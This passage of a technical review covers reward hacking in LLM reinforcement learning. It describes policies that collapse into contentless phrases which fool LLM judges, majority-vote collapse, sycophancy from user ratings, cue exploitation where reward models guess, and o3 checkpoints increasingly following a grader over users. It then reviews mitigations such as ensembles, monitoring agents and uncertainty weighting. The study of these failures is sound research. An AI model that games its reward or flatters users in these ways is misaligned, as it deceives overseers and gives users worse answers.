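The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from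 OpenAI's account how much the ratings contributed.

### Answers with no content

Unlike the policies above, one that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* stopped trying to answer the question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched.

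During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs were the same short phrase, the kind that normally introduces a solution, with no solution after it. Nearly all the others were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

The weakness was hard to see in ordinary tests. The judge was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that compare answers with a reference. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.88. Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving ten answers with no content, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions.

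| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current judges may behave differently. Larger size did not prevent the problem, since the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted far more contentless answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

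Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare their solution with the reference, ignoring the answer they are supposed to grade. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. On GSM8K, the average share of contentless answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of broader reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation fits mathematics much better than other subjects.

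Many normal solutions start with an introductory phrase, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop after it. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.01. By the exponential formula for raw scores, a lead of 0.1 in average score would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000.

Whether this happens can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which a policy was trained on maths problems against a yes-or-no judge. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and the behaviour was established within about 170 steps.

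### Rewards from the policy's own votes

A policy can also collapse when no separate judge scores its answers. When developers have no answer key, they sometimes use *majority voting*. The policy solves a problem several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every solution that matches it gets a reward of 1.

If the majority answer is right, this works as a perfect checker for that problem, with a Youden's J of 1. If the majority answer is wrong, it rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. The error depends on which answer the policy gives most often, not on a feature of the text.

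The reward can still be mostly accurate at first, even on problems where the vote is wrong. If all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, and three answer 12 while the other five each give a different answer, the majority answer is 12. Three solutions then wrongly get a reward of 1, but the other five correctly get 0. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one experiment, 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

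This accuracy disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. Once all eight solutions give the answer 12, all eight rewards are wrong, although the label hasn't changed. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the formula for the KL-penalized optimum to show where majority voting leads. Let p be the majority answer's current share. If the policy fully optimizes the reward while the KL penalty ties it to its current distribution, the new share is

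p′ = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, an answer's share rises from 40% to 64% in the first round, then to 83% and 93% in the next two. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training takes only a partial step each round, so it moves more slowly in the same direction.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as training with the answer key. Later, the voting reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of solutions per problem, but even the most stable combination only delayed the collapse to about step 1,000.

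He and colleagues also trained the model in 25 separate runs, each on a single problem, and rewarded confidence instead of agreement. The correctness of the model's most likely answer changed in only three runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, training just raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

Rewards for confidence can also create habits of style, even when the reward includes no human preference for length or format. One such reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score about 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the policy's uncertainty over all the tokens, and the policy learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

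### Why training on more problems can cause collapse

With majority voting, more training data can make a model less robust, although it usually has the opposite effect. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

Small training sets were safe even when the majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, yet it improved on the test problems. They suggest that with few problems, the model changes only its responses to those problems, not its general behaviour. With 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057, about half as much as with 512.

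Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation in which problems affect one another through shared weights. Each of N problems has two possible answers, A and B, and problem i has a logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

that determines the probability p of answer A. The number uᵢ belongs to this problem alone. The number v is common to all of them, like a general preference for one answer, and λ is the strength of its influence.

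With three votes per problem, the average update to a problem's logit is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at 50%, pushes the policy toward whichever answer is ahead on each problem, and fades as the policy nears certainty. The policy starts out leaning toward A on half of the problems and toward B on the other half, so at first their effects on v cancel. But sampling noise soon tips v slightly to one side. The imbalance then reinforces itself as long as p is between about 21% and 79% on most problems, and shrinks once p moves outside that range.

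The outcome depends on which process is faster. Each problem's own uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects a share from every problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and v has more time to grow. Collapse occurs above a critical number of problems, roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is how far each logit starts from zero, and F\* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations, the collapse threshold corresponds to setting ln(1/δ) to about 2.6.

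This threshold depends strongly on the policy's initial confidence. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives about 500 problems for a policy that starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers and about 4,500 for one that starts with 73%. If initial confidence is above 79%, the model predicts no collapse with any number of problems. In simulations with more problems than the threshold, the policy ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to chance, even though the majority answer had initially been right on 80% of the problems.

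Ding also trained small neural networks to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary network often collapsed, and did so more often with larger training sets. The collapse never happened in a version designed so that no change could push all the answers the same way, but it returned when Ding restored a shared push. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism, at least on a task with two answers.

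The theory is much less reliable as a forecast. Its predictions from the starting network were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though the theory predicted no amplification for it. One reason for these errors is that training changes how strongly problems influence one another, while the theory treats this as constant.

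He and colleagues' experiments broadly fit the theory. With batches of 32, 600 steps of training visit each problem 600 times if the set has 32 problems, but fewer than 40 times if it has 512. The model therefore has far more time to settle each answer separately on the smaller set. A distilled Qwen model, which started out more confident than an ordinary base model of the same size, also stayed stable for longer. But nobody has yet measured the shared influence in a language model and used it to predict a collapse.

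Checking that a policy still gives varied answers would not rule out the problem. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across a batch. The network's answers stayed balanced, but its accuracy fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

### When a habit replaces the answer

Style exploitation differs from collapse in that the rewarded habit can accompany a real answer. A correct solution can have extra length, a warm tone or headings, but a response that consists only of an introductory phrase cannot include a solution.

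The scores in this invented example show why the difference matters:

| Answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Formatted | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Contentless phrase | never right | 0.9 |

Without the contentless phrase, formatting would spread because it raises the score of every answer. The lead of right answers would shrink from 0.4 to 0.3, but training would still favour them. The judge in CHERRL likewise still rewarded quality after every answer contained the planted cue. Quality can still fall if the habit does harm, as it did when longer medical answers contained more false claims.

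The contentless phrase changes the outcome because a policy that is right half the time averages 0.75 with formatted answers and can score higher by switching to the phrase. Once it has switched, training has no right answers left to reinforce. Majority voting has a similar end point, because a policy that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward, and a real solution can't score higher.

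Where the reward model does no better than chance, its score does little to keep the content correct. Whether the policy keeps answering at all depends on whether the reward model scores an empty answer higher than an ordinary attempt.

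## Accurate on most inputs, guessing on some: how the regions affect each other

If a reward model accepts empty answers to one kind of question, the policy may also start giving empty answers to other questions, because the same weights produce all of its answers. An update that makes a habit more common on one prompt usually makes it more common on similar prompts. The policy's behaviour where the reward model is guessing therefore depends partly on rewards elsewhere, and errors from guessing can change the policy's behaviour where the reward model is accurate.

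### A cue that pays in one region

Suppose a reward model is accurate on 90% of prompts. On those prompts, a stock phrase makes answers slightly worse, and the reward model correctly scores them 0.02 lower. On the other 10%, the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but it gives 0.5 extra to any answer with the phrase. Averaged over all prompts, the phrase is worth

0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.032

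A policy that uses the phrase equally often on every prompt can therefore raise its average proxy reward by using it more. If the phrase does the same slight harm everywhere, each added use raises the proxy reward by 0.032 on average and lowers the true reward by 0.02. The phrase raises the average proxy reward as long as the region at chance makes up more than about 4% of the prompts.

A policy that can tell the regions apart gets even more reward by using the phrase only where it raises the score. A difference in topic or wording is enough for this, because training can make a habit depend on either. The policy doesn't need to detect that the reward model is weak there. The table shows how often the KL-penalized optimal policy uses the phrase if the reference model uses it in 20% of its answers.

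| Policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One habit for all prompts | 26% | 86% | 100% |
| Separate habits, accurate region | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Separate habits, region at chance | 97% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Group normalization can give the region at chance more influence. Suppose the scores for a prompt in the accurate region have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the phrase lowers an answer's score by 0.05 standard deviations. In the region at chance, suppose only the phrase changes the score. If a fifth of the answers contain the phrase, its bonus is 2.5 standard deviations, whether the raw bonus is 0.5 or 0.005. A raw bonus of 0.005 would be too small to offset the phrase's penalty in the accurate region, but with normalized scores the phrase has a net value of +0.2 and spreads.

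### When the policy only partly separates the regions

Most real cases probably lie between one habit for all prompts and two independent habits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for this, under idealized assumptions. If training on one prompt shifts the log-odds of a strategy, the strategy's log-odds on another prompt shift by c times as much, where c is a coupling factor. The second prompt is unaffected when c is 0, and the log-odds on both prompts shift equally when c is 1.

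We can apply the same idea to the stock phrase by assuming that an update in one region has c times as much effect in the other. At the start, the phrase becomes more common in the accurate region if 0.05c is greater than 0.018, or c is above about 0.36. With exact average gradients and no KL penalty, its use there rises from 20% to a peak of about 31% if c is 0.5, and about 84% if c is 0.9.

The phrase's frequency in the accurate region declines after the peak. By then most answers in the region at chance contain the phrase, so little is left to reinforce there, and the small penalty in the accurate region slowly removes the phrase from answers in that region. Given enough training, the policy can separate the two regions for any c below 1. But a real run may stop near the peak, and a penalty of 0.02 takes a long time to work.

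### What the accurate region teaches

Transfer also works from the accurate region to the region at chance. If the scores in the region at chance are fresh noise, they don't move the policy in any direction on average, but training on the accurate region still changes how the policy behaves there. Suppose training raises the share of answers that show their working from 20% to 90% in the accurate region. With c at 0.5, the share in the region at chance rises from 20% to 60%, although no reward there favoured it. This helps only if the habit suits those prompts.

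Some evidence suggests that such transfer can be large. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares a policy trained on maths problems with one trained on 5,000 chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics. A preference model scored the chat answers. The chat-trained policy reached 79.2% on MATH-500, and the maths-trained policy reached 79.8%. This result calls for caution, because the experiments with random rewards showed that some models can gain on this benchmark just by changing how they answer.

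Transfer between subjects is also uneven. *When Domains Interact* (2026) studies training on pairs of subjects such as maths, science, logic and puzzles, and reports that the effects are asymmetric and depend on the order of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested more than 100 sequences of training tasks in over 250 new environments and found that salient features drive how an agent's behaviour carries over. This suggests that a habit is more likely to stay within a region if the region's prompts share a conspicuous feature.

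### Clean and mislabelled questions in one run

No published experiment seems to have made a reward model uninformative in one specific region, such as chemistry questions, and then tracked the policy both there and elsewhere. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave an automatic checker wrong answer keys for some maths questions and tracked the policy's accuracy on those questions and on the rest.

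With half of the keys wrong, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base at first rose about equally on the two groups. Later it kept rising on the questions with correct keys and lagged on the others. Yang and colleagues explain the early rise by transfer through shared weights. In their theorem, the average push toward right answers on the mislabelled questions is proportional to

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where ρ is the share of mislabelled questions, γ is the strength of transfer from the correctly labelled ones, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages in the two groups. If G_c equals G_n and γ is 0.5, the push is positive as long as fewer than a third of the questions are mislabelled. The theorem also assumes that the policy initially gives the right answer more often than the wrong one in the key.

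A wrong answer key is worse than guessing, because the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. If the noise were drawn fresh each time, the second term would be zero on average, and any positive transfer would help. By this reasoning, a policy could improve in a region where the reward model is at chance for as long as training on the accurate region kept transferring something useful.

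Some of the wrong keys in this study didn't mislead the policy. Yang and colleagues call a wrong key inactive if the policy never writes the answer it contains. Every answer to that question then gets a 0, and the tied scores provide no training signal. Training on 800 questions with 10% of the keys inactive raised the policy's average on six maths benchmarks from 24.8% to 44.5%. With 50% inactive, more of the training signal was lost and the average reached only 36.1%.

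Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys that the policy can easily match. They started with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had used as labels. A check with GPT-5 Pro, a second model and manual inspection showed that 16.4% of these labels were not reliably wrong, mostly because they were equivalent to the right answer or the problem had several right answers. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems.

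Accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9.0 points below that of a model trained on correct labels, and about the same as that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, with no threshold below which wrong labels did no harm.

The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained one when both had several tries. This resembles majority voting on problems where the vote is wrong, except that the labels here never changed.

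Random labels did even more damage. When the key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike a coin toss, such a key almost always gives every answer a 0, and it rewards an answer, right or wrong, only when the answer happens to match the random number.

Natural errors in answer keys can also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. These errors are closer to those of a real weak region, since many come from ambiguous questions. But Zhu and Kang report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from questions like the mislabelled ones.

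### Reversing the scores for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with PPO and reversed the checker's verdicts on a random share of the questions. On a reversed question, every right answer got a 0 and every wrong answer a 1.

When the verdicts on 40% of the questions were reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. At 50%, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with only 30% reversed.

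Youden's J was 1 or −1 for each question and averaged 0.2, because the reward was reversed on 40% of them. The reversed questions were chosen at random and shared no topic or wording, so the policy couldn't tell them from the rest. It couldn't memorize them either, because the reported 150 steps used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions, and the policy saw few of them more than once. A general improvement in reasoning therefore raised the reward on 60% of the questions and lowered it on 40%, so it was still worth learning.

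The arithmetic is the same as for the stock phrase, except that the habit is a good one. If the region where the reward model guesses had its own subject, the policy could learn to reason badly there and well elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy can tolerate a reward model that is wrong about 40% of *topics*.

The average J was still 0.4 when 30% of the questions were reversed, so it can't explain Llama's collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama and Qwen to how well each model could reason before training. Qwen started so low that part of its gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only 40 common reasoning phrases, without checking any answers, accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. It later fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

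Zhu and Kang object that this kind of noise doesn't represent real checkers, which usually apply fixed rules. The two studies also differ in which mistakes they reward. A reversed verdict rewards every wrong answer equally, which spreads the reward over many mistakes, while a wrong key built from the model's own answers rewards one mistake that is already common and therefore easier to reinforce.

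Lv and colleagues also trained policies for open-ended questions using learned preference models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net margin of only 4% of comparisons. With a 65% accurate model, the policy was clearly worse. That model's scores were also more clustered around the middle, with a variance of 0.067 against 0.194 for the best model, so accuracy may not be the only cause. The paper doesn't break the results down by topic, so they could hide types of question on which even the best model was guessing.

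### Reversing the scores of single answers

Lv and colleagues didn't test reversals of single answers, because they expected these to slow training without much effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues compared both kinds of reversal and found that reversing single answers did more harm. Their policies wrote Python programs, and the checker made new random errors each time a problem came up. The table shows the final reward on held-out problems, which is roughly the share of unit tests passed.

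| Checker's errors | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Reverses 10% of whole groups | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Reverses 10% of single answers | 0.863 | 0.835 |

The rows for single answers rest on only one or two runs per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Part of the explanation is that reversing a whole group changes only the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. Reversing single answers can change the order within a group in many ways, and the effect after normalization has no such simple form.

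Groups in which every answer is right may matter most. Reversing every verdict in the group leaves the scores tied, so the policy learns nothing from it. When verdicts are reversed independently, a group of eight right answers has a 57% chance of at least one false rejection. If there is exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Easy problems then produce strong random updates where there should be none, and these updates affect the policy's behavior on other prompts through the shared weights. A judge that samples its verdicts could have the same effect on prompts the policy already answers well.

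### Weak tests in some of the tasks

Zhang's experiment with the MBPP programming tests comes closest to comparing regions with natural errors. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task and called a task leaky if any program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Of the 250 training tasks, 77 were leaky.

The errors were concentrated in the leaky tasks. During training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these tasks failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% for the other tasks. In an audit of these failures, Zhang found that about 48% of the programs were actually wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the larger test set or disagreements over what the task required.

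Two policies, one trained with the original tests and one with the larger set, then wrote programs for new tasks. On 81 tasks with no sign of leaks, their scores differed by 0.03 points. On 47 leaky tasks, the policy trained with the larger set scored 1.60 points higher. Training with the original tests may therefore have done slight harm in the weak region, with almost no spillover into the other region.

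The evidence for the harm is weak. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60% of the gap, and the result didn't replicate cleanly in two other model families. The lack of spillover is easier to believe, since the mistakes were specific to each task. The tests for leaky tasks erred in one direction, toward accepting wrong programs, so even their verdicts weren't random guesses.

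### Losses outside the training task

Errors in training on one subject can coincide with large drops in accuracy on another. Cai, Wang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025) studied maths training with checkers that sometimes reject right answers and accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Llama-3.2-3B without correcting for these errors lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

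Noisy training doesn't always have this effect. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, maths training with half of the keys inactive raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the same test from 35.8% to 86.7%. The other study used different models, and its errors included rewards for wrong answers, whereas inactive keys only withhold rewards. The Qwen model also started with such a low score that it may mainly have learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form.

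Either way, the change was far larger than most of the differences on maths tests in these studies. Measuring only the training task, or only the region where the reward model is known to be weak, could miss most of a faulty reward's effects.

### Traits that pay across many environments

Some traits are general enough to earn reward in many regions. Several recent theories are meant to predict when training selects such a trait over skills that work in only one region. They mostly concern *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how its answer will be scored and acts accordingly, but the same mathematics applies to simpler habits.

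The basic equation is in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). It treats a policy as a mixture of strategies, each with a share w and an average reward r. If R̄ is the average reward of the whole policy, the logit of each strategy grows at a rate of

w · (r − R̄)

A strategy thus grows quickly if it is common and better than average. The research group Geodesic uses this equation in a toy model of a policy that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and also has a trick that always earns the full reward. Suppose the policy initially tries the honest strategy 30% of the time and the trick 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.26, so the honest strategy grows at a rate of 0.162 and the trick at 0.015.

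Once the honest strategy makes up 97% of answers and the trick 2%, the average reward is about 0.80. The honest strategy then grows at a rate of 0.0039 and the trick at 0.0041. The trick grows faster only because there is little left to gain by being honest. Similarly, a policy that has learned to answer well where the reward model is accurate could start to exploit the region where the model is guessing. This could happen late in training, when that region is the main remaining source of extra reward.

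*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this approach to many environments. In each environment, the average reward is

p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the share of answers that involve reasoning about reward, s is the average reward of those answers and l is the average reward of the others. Reward-seeking spreads while s exceeds l. But training also improves ordinary skills, and if l catches up first, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

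Transfer can determine which happens first. Suppose training covers 100 environments equally, and practicing a trait in one environment has half as much effect in each of the others. That trait receives about 50 times as much reinforcement in each environment as a skill that doesn't transfer. The post therefore hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, a rarer trait needs more environments before it takes over, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

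The post's toy model assumes that transfer between environments is additive and that reward-seeking is a single trait, and the post warns against taking the details too seriously. Geodesic's model covers only one task, and the group lists training on several as an open problem.

There is direct evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, though not that diversity causes it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether models follow their grader or try to help their user. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it might simply have inferred that the user likes it too. The paper therefore used synthetic documents to teach models that the grader and the user or developer wanted opposite things. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training,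 and later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often.

A policy of this kind might not spread a cue to every region. If it can predict what the reward model accepts for a given prompt, it can use the stock phrase only where the phrase raises the reward, and its answers elsewhere will show no sign of the problem. If the reward model's errors are fresh noise, the policy can't predict them, so s equals l and the region gives reward-seeking no advantage. If the errors are fixed, s can exceed l, and improving ordinary skill can't close the gap because the reward model doesn't reward accuracy there.

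## Finding the regions at chance and limiting the damage

A developer who knew which prompts a reward model was guessing on could leave them out of training or pay for better scores on them. The scores alone don't show where the model is guessing, so the developer needs other evidence. Scoring the same answer several times takes little compute and can detect noise that changes from one scoring to the next, but it can't detect errors that repeat every time.

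### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can look for fixed errors by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both studied such ensembles in 2023. The title of the second paper states its conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Disagreement between reward models isn't a reliable guide to difficulty, though. Among the ten reward models of Banerjee and colleagues, the variance of the score gap between the better and the worse answer had a median of 1.38 in ordinary chat but only 0.24 in a set of harder chat pairs, where one would expect more guessing. This may be partly because the gaps were smaller. Tiny disagreements can reverse the order of two answers with almost the same score, so it makes sense to compare the variance with the size of the gap.

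A more basic limitation is that disagreement can't reveal errors that all the models learned from the same data. If the preference data favour bullet points, all ten models may add about 0.5 to the score of any answer that has them. Averaging the scores keeps the whole bonus, and the models' agreement makes it look reliable.

Language-model judges share errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges provide only about two effective votes. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. If nine judges are equivalent to two, ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.3.

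### Watching the policy during training

Another approach is to check the policy's answers periodically with a better judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also graded the policy on separate test prompts with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. A constant bias in either judge can't produce such a split, but this comparison would miss an error that both judges share.

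Averages over all prompts can also hide failures on particular prompts. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compared answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints and looked for cases where the learned reward rose while outside judges' scores fell. In 3 of 12 settings, such cases did not show up in the checkpoint averages. A developer who suspects that the reward model is guessing would therefore be sensible to break the results down by type of prompt.

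Wang and colleagues, who used CHERRL to plant cues in a judge's score, also built an agent to find when a policy starts to exploit a cue. The agent sees the training step, prompt, answer, overall score and rubric, but not the clean score or the planted cue. It compares early and late answers, proposes a cue, measures how often that cue appears, and narrows down the training step at which it began to spread.

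Across six runs, the best version of the agent placed the onset of exploitation an average of 20 steps from the reference onset. Its largest error was 82 steps, for the rigid structure, whose reference onset was uncertain by 142 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation of a single cue, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms or performance on several cues at once. The agent also finds an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and it doesn't repair the reward.

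### Penalties and weights for uncertain scores

An estimate of uncertainty can also change the reward directly. The usual method, which Banerjee and colleagues trace to Coste and colleagues, replaces an ensemble's average score with

penalized score = mean − λ · variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This lowers the score of an answer that the models disagree about. But only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the penalty has no effect where the ensemble is equally unsure about all of them.

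Banerjee and colleagues propose limiting the policy's movement instead. For a single prompt, their *variance-weighted trust region* requires that

½ · Σ σ²(y) · (π(y) − π₀(y))² ≤ ε

where σ²(y) is the variance of answer y's score and ε is the size of the region. The policy can move a lot of probability between answers with reliable scores, but little to or from answers with uncertain ones. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, among constraints of this quadratic form, this one minimizes the chance of making the policy worse. The proof assumes small steps and normally distributed errors that average zero.

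The constraint is impractical for whole answers because their probabilities are too small to compute with. Their practical method, RAPO, therefore keeps PPO and its KL limit but replaces the score R(y) with

(R(y) − c) / σ²(y)

where c is the average score for the prompt, with reliable scores counting for more. Suppose two answers score 10 and 9, with variances of 4 and 1. A penalty with λ at 1 gives 6 and 8, which reverses their order. RAPO gives +0.2 and −0.2, which keeps the order but shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.4.

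The comparison of methods used an ensemble of 20 reward models, with a separate reward model as the true reward. The table shows how likely training was to leave the policy worse than it started.

| Policy | Method | Tightest limit on movement | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | penalty, λ = 0.1 | 15.7% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% |
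| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | penalty, λ = 0.1 | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAPO | 7.0% | 4.7% |

The penalty hardly helped, while RAPO greatly reduced the risk for the larger model. But the risk measure doesn't show how much improvement was lost by making the policy more cautious. RAPO also can't protect against an error that all the models share. For example, if every model gives a bonus to bullet points, that bonus has low variance, so RAPO leaves it at full weight.

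Abahana found that an uncertainty penalty had a somewhat larger effect, lowering the rate of local reward hacking from 14.5% to about 11%. But the 95% interval for the unpenalized rate runs from 10.2% to 18.8%, so the difference could be due to chance.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by training one reward model to predict a range of plausible ratings for each answer. They use held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that about 90% contain the actual rating. The score is the middle of the predicted distribution, and a wider range means the score is less certain.

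During GRPO training, the method converts the width into a noise variance for each answer and subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores. What remains is the estimated signal variance. Each answer's advantage then gets a weight of

signal variance / (signal variance + that answer's noise variance)

Pan and colleagues say that their method matches ordinary GRPO when every answer in a group is equally uncertain. But under their formula, the advantages are multiplied by the square root of the signal's share of the variance. If noise accounts for three-quarters of the variance, every advantage is halved, and if noise accounts for all of it, the advantages almost vanish. This shrinkage would restore the protection that group normalization removes in a region at chance. The method may also suppress some useful scores, because it treats the full width of the range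 as the half-width when converting it to a noise variance, which overstates that variance fourfold if the errors are normal.

Pan and colleagues have measured how well the reward model predicts ratings, but leave tests of the method during policy training to future work. On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, the model explained 54% of the variance in helpfulness among the half of answers it was most certain about, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on a random half. They warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy's answers change.

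### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker makes random errors at known rates, its marks can be corrected on average. Let a be its false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, so that Youden's J is 1 − a − b. The corrected mark is

(mark − a) / J

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, so J is 0.5. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same averages a perfect checker would give.

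The correction adds no information. Subtracting a has no effect once the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and dividing by J only makes the updates larger, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. With GRPO, the division also cancels unless it comes after group normalization.

Dividing by J also magnifies the noise. Training needs roughly 1/J² times as many answers to measure the direction of an update as precisely as it would with a perfect checker. That is 4 times as many when J is 0.5, 100 times when J is 0.1 and 2,500 times when J is 0.02. When J is 0, the division is undefined and no number of answers would help.

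When J is near zero, a small error in estimating it can also reverse the direction of training. If J is really +0.03 and the estimate is −0.03, the correction rewards wrong answers. For a checker that accepts about half of right and wrong answers alike, estimating J with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 of each with trusted labels.

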